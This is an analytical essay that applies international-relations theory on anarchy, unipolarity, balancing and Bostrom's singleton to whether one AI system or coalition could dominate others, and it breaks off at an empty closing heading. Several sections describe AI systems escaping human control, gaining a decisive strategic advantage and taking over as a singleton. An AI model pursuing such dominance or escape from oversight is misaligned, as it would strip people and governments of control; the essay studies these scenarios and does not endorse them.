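# Could one AI system or coalition end anarchy among AIs, and would its rule last?

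## What anarchy, unipolarity and a singleton are

In international relations, anarchy means that the actors in a system have no authority above them that can make and enforce rules. It does not mean disorder, since states in anarchy trade, sign treaties and often keep the peace for decades. But when one of them breaks a promise, the others have no police force to call. AI systems that acted on their own, with no institution able to hold them to rules, would be in much the same position toward one another as states are today.

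Anarchy among AIs might never come about, or might not last. One AI system or coalition could gain so large a lead that no rival ever appears, or could subdue the rivals it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), calls this outcome a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Several other arrangements resemble a singleton but differ from it only in whether the strongest actor governs the rest.

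### Anarchy and hierarchy

The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, in which some actors hold authority over others. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, built his theory on this contrast. Structural realists explain what states do mainly by the structure of the system around them, and much less by their governments or ideals. A citizen who is robbed can go to the police, but a state that is invaded has to rely on its own army and any allies willing to help. Waltz calls this self-help.

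New technology does not end anarchy by itself. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz distinguishes changes in the system from changes of the system. He considers nuclear weapons the greatest change in the system in modern history. They decisively altered how some states protect themselves, but international politics remained a matter of self-help. He argues that democracy would not end self-help either, because even if every state became democratic, none could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy. By this reasoning, a very capable AI controlled by one government would also be a change in the system, unless somebody used it to rule.

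Today's AI systems are not in anarchy with one another, because each is run by a person or company that answers to a government, and the government can in principle order a shutdown. Only the governments are in anarchy. Anarchy among AIs would therefore require systems that have escaped this control, or systems tied so closely to rival states that the states' rivalry becomes a rivalry between the systems.

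Without an authority over them, even actors who want the same thing can fail to cooperate. Robert Jervis (1978) illustrates this in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with a parable from Rousseau. If hunters trap a stag together, they all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody gains by leaving as long as the rest stay. But a hunter who suspects that another may be unable to resist a rabbit does better to chase one himself, and if he voices the suspicion, the others have reason to suspect him. Jervis adds that states are worse off than the hunters, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a neighbour that is content now may not remain so.

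### Poles, balancing and the security dilemma

The polarity of an anarchic system is the number of great powers, or poles, it contains. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) gives the usual definition of a pole. It is a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and that excels in all of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar. According to the paper, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. In 2006 the remaining pole, the United States, accounted for roughly a quarter of world output and 46 per cent of world military spending.

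Population and territory matter little for an AI system, but the rest of the definition still applies. A system that was far better than all others at writing software but depended on them for chips and electricity would lead in one field without being a pole.

Weaker states may balance against a stronger one, which means building up their own arms or forming alliances to check it. One of Waltz's examples is Napoleon's France, which Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia fought in shifting coalitions until together they defeated it. Waltz expects states to eventually balance against the United States too, though other scholars dispute how soon.

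Arms that a state acquires only for protection can set off the same response, because they make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid a coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies, and the Germans knew that their own trade and colonies were vulnerable to it. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the king that if that fleet ever became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis concedes that the German fleet really was aimed at Britain, so the case mixes misplaced fear with justified fear. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) treats the purer form of the argument, that states with compatible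 goals can still end up at war, as one of Jervis's two essential contributions.

That argument applies to any actors, not just states, that can harm each other, cannot be confident about each other's intentions, and have defences that can also be used as weapons.

### The singleton

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In his sense, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it.

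The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a vast bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine of this kind might enforce a few background conditions, such as general security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. The world under it could still contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

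Bostrom's least familiar example is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might require its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect those who only pretend to, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If its rules are extensive enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated way, he counts the result as a singleton.

This case fits awkwardly with the definition of anarchy, because nobody stands above the agents. They police each other, which is closer to very successful self-help than to government. The dependable test of whether anarchy has ended is whether something will reliably stop an actor that breaks the rules. A code with real sanctions passes this test. Another of Bostrom's examples, a world in which all advanced cultures happen to converge on the same values, passes only if something holds them to those values.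 Otherwise anarchy remains, and although it is not dangerous for now, it could become so again if a culture changed its mind.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every participant would prefer to avoid. That is his main reason for thinking that a good one might be desirable. The drawback is that nothing outside a singleton can correct it. When a state ruins its economy, competitors overtake it and some of its people leave, but a bad singleton has no competitors and its people have nowhere else to go.

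### Degrees of dominance

The strongest state in a unipolar system has no equal, but it does not govern the other states. They keep their own armies and laws, and no authority protects them from the strongest state or from each other. A unipolar system is therefore still anarchic, and only a singleton ends anarchy for everyone. Two arrangements fall between unipolarity and a singleton.

| Arrangement | Position of the strongest actor | Is there anarchy? |
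|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | Far more resources than anyone else | Yes |
| Loose leadership | Others also follow it on some matters, by consent or under pressure | Yes |
| Empire | It also rules some of the others directly | Not within its borders, but beyond them |
| Singleton | It has authority over everyone and can stop any challenger | No |

NATO after the Cold War is an example of loose leadership. Waltz writes that Washington largely made the alliance's policies, and he argues that American dominance suppressed the balancing that European states might otherwise have directed at one another. Those states still governed themselves and could have left. Many writers would call the United States in this role a hegemon, but the word also applies to powers that rule outright, so it doesn't by itself show whether anarchy has ended.

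A rising power need not move through the rows in order. Ikenberry and colleagues argue that unipolarity describes the distribution of material resources, while hegemony and empire describe political relationships, and that a state may have dominant resources without turning them into influence. A world republic could also form by consent, with no superpower behind it. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

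Writers on AI do not always distinguish these terms. Zweibelson (2023), a military strategist, imagines that an AI singleton might end war permanently or provoke a catastrophic war between those who have one and those trying to build one. In Bostrom's sense of the term, that war would be over whether there will be a singleton at all, because an actor that others can still fight this way is at most a sole great power.

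### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is the stage between a lead and a singleton. Bostrom uses the term for a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes this definition and adopts a more specific one, under which the actor must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. An actor that could defeat any army but had no answer to a rival's hidden missile submarines would not meet Takahashi's definition. Whether an actor has the advantage also depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction.

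An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. According to a 2020 blog summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the United States had a decisive advantage in nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War and could have established a singleton, but a war of conquest would have done too much moral, economic, political and human damage. The United States could destroy cities, but it is doubtful that it could have dominated the world, because it had few bombs in those first years and Soviet armies stood in the middle of Europe. Its restraint is therefore some evidence about how an actor close to a decisive advantage behaves, but much less about one that has it.

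The same summary lists reasons why a machine might also hold back. Its goals might have a ceiling beyond which more resources would add nothing it values. It might follow a decision rule that does not seek the best possible result, or be too uncertain about its chances of success. Human conspirators also have to worry that a smaller group of insiders may overthrow them once they have won.

### Who the dominant actor could be

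The simplest candidate is one AI system acting on its own goals. Many copies of one model could also count as a single actor, provided they act together. Bostrom's usage requires this. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to his book, describes a singleton as "internally coordinated" and without opponents. Takahashi notes that such coordination is physically limited because messages between distant copies travel no faster than light. A theorem about distributed computing also shows that a network cannot guarantee all at once that every copy has the same information, that every copy always responds, and that the network keeps working when connections fail. Takahashi admits that engineers can often get round this by waiting. But where speed of response decides a contest, there is a limit to the advantage gained by adding copies.

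A third possibility is an AI together with its developer, though people may dispute who the actor is in that case. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a powerful system for only a few hours, or whether a military coup could do so by holding it for a few days. If so, the actor would be a faction inside a company or a government.

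Finally, a state could use AI as one of its means of power. The literature on great powers applies most directly to this case, because the actor is still a state, with territory to defend and a population to feed. It applies least to a lone AI, which would have neither and might depend on people to supply its hardware and electricity.

### Three courses

Anarchy among AIs may never arise, because the first system to get far enough ahead could prevent others from being built. *AI Reading Group Thoughts (1/?)*, a post on an online forum, calls a system "tipping point AI" if it, "or its controller", could stop others from building AIs. Under this definition the AI needs no ambitions of its own, since a government or company could use it to stop rivals.

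Anarchy among AIs of comparable strength may also be temporary, ending when one outgrows, defeats or absorbs the others, or when they agree to merge. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors prevent any system from gaining a decisive advantage, but a shift in power could still produce a singleton later.

Anarchy may also persist. In one version, which Takahashi calls the ecosystem scenario, AI performance reaches a limit before any system gains a decisive advantage. Many AIs then depend on each other, and people depend on them as they do on power grids, so nobody can switch them off. This mutual dependence is still anarchy because it gives no one authority over the rest. Takahashi also allows for a world in which machines never learn to operate without human instructions. Anarchy would then remain among states that use AI but would not arise among the AIs.

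Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He presents this as an opinion and supports it mainly with the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international bodies.

Almost all the evidence on these courses is indirect. Nobody has ever governed the whole world, and no AI systems have yet competed as independent powers. The only modern example of a sole great power among states is the United States since the end of the Cold War. Researchers have therefore studied theories about how states behave, regions that a single conqueror united, computer simulations of warring territories, and mathematical models of growth, conflict and the pursuit of power. They have also measured how far the leading AI developers are ahead of the rest. Those measurements concern real AI systems, but they don't measure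 rule over others.

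## Theory on whether rivals rise against a sole great power

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States as the only great power, most scholars of international relations expected this to be brief. If concentrated power alarms everyone who lacks it, any sole great power will provoke challengers, and an AI system or coalition far ahead of the rest presumably would too. Others came to think that a large enough lead deters challengers, because they would lose too much by trying. The 35 years since the Soviet collapse allow a rough check on both predictions.

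### The case for a short lead

Waltz considers unipolarity the least durable distribution of power. He argues that a sole great power takes on too many tasks beyond its own borders and weakens itself in the long run. Even one that behaves with restraint worries weaker states, because they cannot tell how it will behave later, and some of them respond by balancing against it. During the Cold War each superpower had to reckon with the other. Afterwards Washington could act abroad or not, as it pleased, and Waltz thinks this made its policy capricious. Other governments can't plan around such a leader, even if it means no harm. His example of capricious policy is Bosnia, where by his account the United States did nothing about a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

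In his 1993 article *The Unipolar Illusion*, another realist, Christopher Layne, argued that challengers arise because economies and technologies grow at different speeds in different countries. The leader's share of world power shrinks whenever others grow faster. A country that has become rich has more interests abroad to defend, and since no higher authority will defend them, it acquires the arms of a great power and copies the methods of the strongest. Layne expected a multipolar world between 2000 and 2010.

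Waltz applied similar reasoning to particular countries in 2000. He thought China would become a great power without trying very hard, provided it stayed united and competently governed. Its economy could keep growing at 7 to 9 per cent a year for another decade or more, doubling every eight to ten years. He expected Japan to build nuclear weapons as memories of the Second World War faded, because he thought countries rich enough to be great powers rarely refuse that role for long. The European Union had the people, money and technology to be a great power, but it could act abroad only with the consent of all its members. He saw Russia as a more distant prospect.

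Waltz admits that his theory cannot predict when a new balance will form. He also denies that it requires every state to balance against a stronger power. Some states prefer to join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning, and weak and divided states may fail to combine even when strongly provoked, as he says has long been true of the Western Hemisphere. These concessions are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because it is compatible with thirty or even sixty years without a rival coalition. They also limit its use for AI, where a lead of a few years might be long enough to determine whether a rival can emerge.

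### The threshold argument

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that this broke with the prevailing view of the 1990s. Wohlforth's central idea is that once the strongest state's share of power passes some threshold, a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly", a phrase Layne quotes from a later chapter by Wohlforth. This implies that opposition grows with the leader's strength while resistance still has a chance, then falls away beyond the threshold.

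The argument therefore depends on the American lead being of a new kind, and Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) give evidence for this in *American Primacy in Perspective* by going through the main components of national power. The United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined. It spent three times as much on military research and development as the next six powers together, and its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. Britain, the leading commercial and naval power of the nineteenth century, never led in so many areas at once. In the early 1870s Britain and the United States each produced 24 per cent of the output of the six leading powers, and both France and Russia had larger armies and military budgets than Britain. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States produced 46 per cent of the output of the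 seven major powers by 2006.

The United States also kept its lead cheaply, spending about 4 per cent of its output on the military in 2006, compared with an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970. Waltz's argument from overreach applies less readily to a leader that keeps its position at this cost than to one that strains to keep it.

Brooks and Wohlforth give location as much weight as size. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbours on the others, while its potential challengers in 2002 (China, Russia, Japan and Germany) all had strong states nearby. If China built forces large enough to challenge Washington, its neighbours would feel threatened long before Washington did, and they would arm against China. A Eurasian challenger would therefore provoke its neighbours to balance against it. Distance also makes the United States less frightening,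 because it is poorly placed to seize other states' land, whereas earlier contenders for dominance, such as Napoleon's France, specialised in doing so.

The remaining route is an alliance, and there the leader has the advantage of being one government. An opposing coalition would have to agree on aims, share costs and coordinate several armies while the United States watched. Some of its most useful members would be American allies, who would first have to give up the benefits of being allies. Layne, who sets out this argument to criticise it, adds that no other state is strong enough to shelter smaller ones from American reprisals, so whoever moves first has to face the United States alone.

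Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that coalitions have several times stopped a state from becoming dominant, but none has overthrown a state that already was. This is weaker evidence than it first appears because, by their own account, no earlier modern state was as dominant as the United States, so no coalition had the chance to try.

### Why no coalition formed

Layne returned to the question in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) and conceded that his forecast and Waltz's had been wrong, for several reasons. Realists, he writes, had overlooked that middling powers have reasons to side with the leader as well as to oppose it. Internal problems also held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. And opposing a state that is already dominant is harder than stopping one on the rise, which is Wohlforth's own point.

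Layne thinks many other states still wanted a counterweight to the United States and were pursuing one by quieter means. One is economic prebalancing, in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first and postpones the arms build-up that might provoke the leader. Layne reads China's talk of a "peaceful rise" this way. Another is what he calls leash-slipping, in which states that don't fear an American attack build up their forces anyway so they can run their own foreign policy.

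If prebalancing is real, a decade without an arms build-up is weak evidence that a state has given up competing, because a state that is growing first and arming later looks the same for a long time. The two differ only in whether they eventually spend their wealth on weapons, as China has begun to do. *The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan 2026) cites an estimate that China's nuclear arsenal has tripled since 2020 and describes a military build-up aimed at American influence in the western Pacific. The other large powers fit Wohlforth's account better, since none of them has made a comparable effort against Washington.

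A third form, soft balancing, uses diplomacy, international institutions and international law to constrain and delegitimise the leader without threatening it militarily. The usual example is the opposition of France, Germany and Russia to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a 2011 special issue of the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, little came of this opposition beyond one widely mocked meeting of the war's European opponents, the "chocolate summit", shortly after Baghdad fell.

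Brooks and Wohlforth answered the general claim a year before the invasion. They argue that real balancing is costly and that its surest sign is higher defence spending, yet most major powers had cut theirs as a share of output since 1995. They attribute most other apparent balancing to different motives. Leaders gain at home by criticising Washington, and Russia sold arms to China partly to slow the decline of its defence industry. Their reply is persuasive for the episodes they discuss, but it doesn't rule out prebalancing, because a state that is postponing its arms build-up will also have low defence spending.

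Stephen Walt, whose views Layne summarises, holds that states balance against threats, not against power as such. How threatening a state is depends on its strength, its distance, its offensive weapons and the intentions others see in it. On this view, the United States met little resistance mainly because it seemed less threatening, not because resisting it was too costly. It was far away, did not annex land, and faced major powers that mostly had nuclear forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate. Layne objects that intentions are a poor guide in a unipolar world, because misjudging the intentions of an overwhelmingly strong state is far more dangerous than misjudging those of one power among several.

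The two explanations imply different responses to a less gentle leader. If other states hold back because resistance is hopeless, they will do so under almost any leader, but if they hold back because the leader seems harmless, they will stop once that changes. The United States has provided something close to a test of this since January 2025.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Mohan, an Indian scholar writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the world is still unipolar and that the United States has prevailed in a test of its dominance. The second Trump administration imposed tariffs on nearly every country, seized the president of Venezuela, bombed Iranian nuclear sites and demanded ownership of Greenland, which belongs to an ally. The European Union accepted the tariffs with little protest because it needed American support in Ukraine, and Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United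 States. India refused many American demands but avoided an open quarrel. Only China retaliated, and its restrictions on exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need, led the United States to negotiate.

For about a year, no coalition formed against the United States, even though it had stopped trying to look harmless. This supports the threshold argument and counts against the view that American benevolence had kept the peace. The evidence is still thin, because frightened states take time to arm. Mohan himself reports that NATO members have pledged to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of output by 2035, and that many South Koreans want nuclear weapons. Both developments resemble Layne's leash-slipping, although NATO members are also arming against Russia and because Washington asked them to.

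In *The Unipolar Delusion* (2026), Giorgi Gvalia and Bidzina Lebanidze argue instead that the world is no longer unipolar but the United States keeps acting as if it were. Their main example is the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The air campaign was a tactical success, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and mines. Higher oil prices enriched Russia. The United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles it had set aside for the Pacific. An agreement in June reopened the strait but did not settle the conflict.

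A great power's failure to impose its will on Iran is weak evidence about how many great powers there are, and Brooks and Wohlforth complained in 2002 that critics kept redefining unipolarity as the ability to solve every problem alone. The shifted missile defences are better evidence. A leader that has to strip one region of defences to fight in another has less margin than the United States had in 2002, and a rival on the scale of China can take advantage of that. The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* similarly argues that American commitments now exceed American means, which is the overreach that Waltz expected.

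The economic gap first widened and then closed quickly.

| Year | Second-largest economy compared with the American | American military spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Japan, about half | More than the next 15 to 20 countries combined (planned for 2003) | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| 2006 | Japan, about a third | 66 per cent of the total for the seven major powers | Ikenberry and colleagues |
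| 2025–26 | China, about two-thirds | About $1 trillion, more than the next several major powers combined | Mohan |

China's economy has grown from a fifth the size of America's in 2006 to two-thirds, a faster gain than Brooks and Wohlforth's 2002 account would suggest. They cited an estimate by China's own intelligence agency that by 2020 the country would have between a third and a half of America's overall capabilities.

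Whether an economy two-thirds the size of the leader's makes China a pole depends on the definition of a pole. Mohan requires a pole to project military force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. China lacks the bases, the allies and a widely used currency. An essay from the Cato Institute uses a much lower standard and notes that scholars have counted Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. Mohan's standard seems too strict, because the Soviet Union probably would not have met it, and the Cold War would then not count as bipolar.

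Mohan has since partly changed his view. His September 2026 newspaper column, *India may want a multipolar world*, describes a world economy with a "G2 structure", dominated by America and China, while Russia's army and reach complicate the strategic picture. In 2023, Brooks and Wohlforth's *The Myth of Multipolarity* still rejected both the bipolar and the multipolar descriptions.

No forecast was entirely right. The date by which Layne expected a multipolar world passed without one, Japan has no nuclear weapons, and the European Union still depends on American protection. Wohlforth was right that no coalition would form, but he expected that no state would be able to take on the United States for many decades. After 27 years, China can do so in trade and, near its own coast, perhaps in arms. It got there mostly by growing inside a world economy that the United States led, not by forming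 an alliance against it. Of the causes realists cited, uneven growth mattered far more than fear.

Wohlforth saw a different danger to unipolarity, that the United States would fail to stay involved in the world. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, thinks something like this has now happened. He argues that the American-led order ended because the United States no longer wanted to maintain it, though it still had the means.

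### Whether the conditions would hold for an AI leader

These writers do not discuss AI systems as powers in their own right, so applying their arguments to an AI leader is an inference. The American case suggests that a lead lasts when it covers every field, followers catch up slowly and struggle to unite against the leader, and geography keeps the leader safe and unthreatening to others.

Broad power would be hard for an AI to achieve. China forced a stronger economy to negotiate by restricting a single input, rare earths. An AI leader would be open to the same pressure at more points, such as chips, electricity and repairs, unless it controlled those supplies or could replace them. A government that used AI would start from a better position because it already has territory, industry and an army.

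Rivals also have to know they are behind to be discouraged from competing. Brooks and Wohlforth stress that the major powers recognised the American lead, which was easy to see because anyone could count aircraft carriers and read defence budgets. An AI developer can keep its best system secret, and rivals that underestimate its lead will go on competing even if the lead is large enough to win a war.

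Slow catching up looks like the condition least likely to hold for AI. China had to build factories and train workers for two decades to go from a fifth of American output to two-thirds. A follower in AI can use published methods, hire the leader's staff or steal the finished model. An AI lead would resemble the American one only if the leader could prevent this, or if its progress sped up further progress enough to keep widening the gap. Otherwise the leader would have to use its advantage soon or lose it, a pressure the United States never faced. That would make the leader more dangerous to its rivals and give them more reason to act early.

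AI systems might find it easier or harder than states do to form a coalition against a leader. They might combine more easily, particularly if they were copies of one model and could communicate quickly. But a leader that could read its rivals' messages might detect a coalition in its first days and punish the member that proposed it. Weaker parties, such as companies or states that depended on the leading AI for their daily work, might also be unwilling to join, much as European governments gave way on tariffs because they needed American help in Ukraine.

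Geography would do little to protect an AI leader. Its data centres would be in particular countries, within reach of missiles and the host government's police, so it would be only as safe as its host could make it. Distance would not reassure anyone else either, because oceans don't slow cyberattacks as they slow armies, and an AI able to carry out such attacks could threaten every state as a close neighbour could. Part of the geographical argument might still apply if the followers were states, since they would live next to each other and might distrust their neighbours more than the leader.

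Rivals would also have weaker reasons to stay calm. The major powers could tolerate American dominance partly because the United States was not trying to take their land, and their nuclear weapons would have protected them if it had tried. An actor seeking to become a singleton would threaten their independence directly, and they would lose that protection if its technology could find or disable their nuclear forces. Layne's objection to trusting a leader's intentions also applies with more force to a machine, because other actors know even less about a machine's goals than about a foreign government's. An AI leader might therefore face more determined opposition than the United States did, from opponents less able to act on it.

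How quickly the lead appeared would then matter a great deal. Brooks and Wohlforth found precedents for stopping a state from becoming dominant, but none for overthrowing one that already was. If an AI lead grew in public over several years, opponents could try to stop it while they still had the means. If it grew within weeks, or in secret, they would probably learn of it only when overthrowing a dominant power was the only option left.

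## Theory on whether fear and conflict persist under a sole great power

Realists disagree about how dangerous the world is for everyone else if no coalition stops or overthrows the leader. They agree that war between great powers ends, because it needs at least two of them. Wohlforth went further in 1999 and argued that a sole great power makes the world more peaceful in general, since it can settle other states' quarrels and few of them would risk making it an enemy. Monteiro disputes this in *Unrest Assured*.

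### Fear without a protector

Monteiro sorts the other states, which remain in anarchy, by whether they could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker. Those that could are major powers, including all the nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The rest are minor powers, from Japan to the Pacific island of Niue.

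Major powers can go along with the leader because their survival is not at stake. Most minor powers go along too, since they would lose a fight. Some refuse, which Monteiro attributes partly to the leader's alliances. The leader needs partners in each region, and those partners' local enemies then face a neighbour backed by the strongest state. A government that finds its situation intolerable will take large risks, as Japan did in 1941 and Egypt and Syria did in 1973 when they attacked countries they knew to be stronger.

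When there are several great powers, a threatened state can look for one to protect it. Under unipolarity, a state threatened by the sole great power has no other to turn to, a condition Monteiro calls extreme self-help. After the 1991 Gulf War the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a state has to deter the leader by its own means, and the most reliable is a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack.

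The leader could no longer coerce a state that had weapons strong enough to deter an attack, so it demands that the state give up its weapons programme. The state will probably lose if it refuses and fights, but refusal can still be the better gamble because complying would certainly leave it defenceless. The leader, expecting the state to get the weapons eventually, may prefer to attack before it does. War can therefore break out even if neither side wants conquest.

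### Three strategies for the sole power

How often this happens, and to whom, depends on what the leader does about existing borders, alliances and the distribution of power. Monteiro calls it defensive dominance when the leader tries to preserve all three, as the United States did in most of the world between 1990 and 2001. War is still possible, because some states arm in case the leader changes its mind, and others make small changes to test what it will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that Washington would let it pass, and by Monteiro's account American leaders did not know at first whether they would.

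A leader at war also has less attention for everyone else. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India discovered Pakistani troops in the Indian-controlled part of Kashmir. The resulting Kargil War was the only war between major powers in the period Monteiro studied, and he counts its timing in favour of his theory. The timing is weak support, because he also reports that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier.

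Offensive dominance means changing the existing order in the leader's favour. The main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to replace a hostile government and end its supposed weapons programmes. Other governments concluded that nuclear weapons could deter such an attack. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea had nuclear weapons, and Iran stepped up its own nuclear programme.

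Under the third strategy, disengagement, the leader leaves other regions alone. It fights fewer wars, but Monteiro expects the states in those regions to fight each other in its absence. The leader itself gains peace only if it withdraws from every region and gives up all its alliances, because a partly withdrawn leader still frightens the states that resist it. The United States has never tried this, so the prediction is untested. Monteiro thinks a new sole power will begin with some form of dominance, out of habit or temptation, and may turn to disengagement as dominance becomes more burdensome.

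### How warlike the American period was

Between the end of the Cold War and 2011, the United States was at war in 13 of 22 years, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro compares this with earlier periods by counting great-power years, each of which is one great power in one calendar year. The last column below instead divides his count of wars by the length of each period.

| Period | Great-power years spent at war | New wars per 100 great-power years | New wars involving a great power per 100 calendar years |
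|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 16% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, one great power | 59% | 18.2 | 18 |

The last row describes only the United States, while the averages for earlier periods include countries such as Austria-Hungary in their quiet decades, so the first two columns make unipolarity look by far the most warlike arrangement. Counted by calendar year, wars involving a great power began more often before 1945 than after 1990, and the earlier ones included two world wars. Monteiro's figures are good evidence that dominance did not bring the dominant state peace, but they reveal little about the danger to everyone else.

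Wohlforth (2012) made a similar objection in a review that otherwise praised the article. He wrote that calling the United States the only great power and then counting the years that great powers spend at war is "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" By every other measure he considered, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

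Wohlforth also doubted that unipolarity had caused most of the fighting. Well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a theory about the fears of states explains little about insurgents. Monteiro had also not shown that minor powers are safer when they can choose among patrons. Great powers often abandon their clients, and many scholars think superpower patronage made regional wars during the Cold War deadlier. Wohlforth thought unipolarity allowed the American interventions but did not require them, so Washington might learn to avoid such wars, as it did for a time after Korea and Vietnam.

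Later events have supported Monteiro more than Wohlforth on that last point. Monteiro expected Iran to keep seeking a nuclear capability and the United States to use force against it if necessary. The American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the war of 2026 match that forecast, but it is less clear how much credit his theory deserves, because some scholars think the world was no longer unipolar by then. Wohlforth acknowledged in 1999 that his argument applied less well to conflicts between a second-rank power and a weaker state without close ties to the leader. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was outside NATO, fits that description.

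Wohlforth conceded that peace among the major powers depends on the leader choosing to provide security in the main regions. The two scholars therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both hold that much depends on how the leader behaves under unipolarity, but they differ over how strongly its position pushes it towards war.

### Why great powers seek hegemony

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, has a different reason for thinking that dominance does not end insecurity. In Waltz's theory, states want enough power to be safe, and many later realists have warned that seeking more provokes resistance. Mearsheimer founded offensive realism, which holds that states can never be sure how much power is enough. As Sempa (2002) summarises it, every great power puts survival first, and more power always improves its chances, so it tries to gain as much as circumstances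 allow. It would stop only if it achieved global hegemony, which no state has done.

Most states are too weak to seek hegemony, and they could lose what they have if they tried and failed. The states that are strong enough bid for hegemony in their own region, according to *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer (2014) says the best survival strategy is to become a regional hegemon and make sure that no other hegemon emerges elsewhere.

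He and Joshua Byun explained the second half of that advice in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). They define a regional hegemon as a great power that could easily defeat any plausible combination of its neighbours in a conventional war. They consider the United States, which has dominated the Western Hemisphere since the late nineteenth century, the only one in modern history. It is not a global hegemon because it still has military rivals abroad.

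In this theory, the "stopping power of water" is the main thing that confines great powers to their own regions. People live on land, so the decisive form of power is an army that can seize land, but landing an army on a defended coast across an ocean is extremely difficult. Byun and Mearsheimer infer that the worst threats come from neighbours. A state that dominates its region has no neighbour that poses such a threat.

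Byun and Mearsheimer argue that two regional hegemons could not ignore each other even if an ocean separated them. A great power with strong neighbours has to keep most of its forces at home, but a hegemon can send them abroad. It could station troops near its distant peer, arm one of the peer's neighbours or support rebels inside the peer's borders. Each hegemon would therefore want to stir up trouble in the other's region first.

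They cite Imperial Germany, which plotted in Mexico during the First World War. Its ambassador in Washington wrote in 1915 that Germany was safe from American aggression as long as the Mexican question occupied the United States. The case shows that a government can reason as the theory expects, but Germany was still fighting for dominance in Europe. Byun acknowledges that no direct test exists, since there have never been two regional hegemons at once.

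Most of their colleagues are unconvinced. Byun said that at a 2024 workshop of 14 realist experts, only he and Mearsheimer thought a second regional hegemon would be very threatening to the United States. One reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons protect the American homeland whoever dominates Asia. Another, raised by an audience member at the talk, is that two hegemons that could watch each other closely should be able to agree to stay out of each other's regions, and either could punish a breach in kind. Mearsheimer replied that whoever moves first forces the other to fight close to home. The questioner answered that retaliation would still work unless the first move was crippling. That seems right, so the dispute depends on how much damage a first move can do, which new technology could change.

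### Whether AI removes the obstacles

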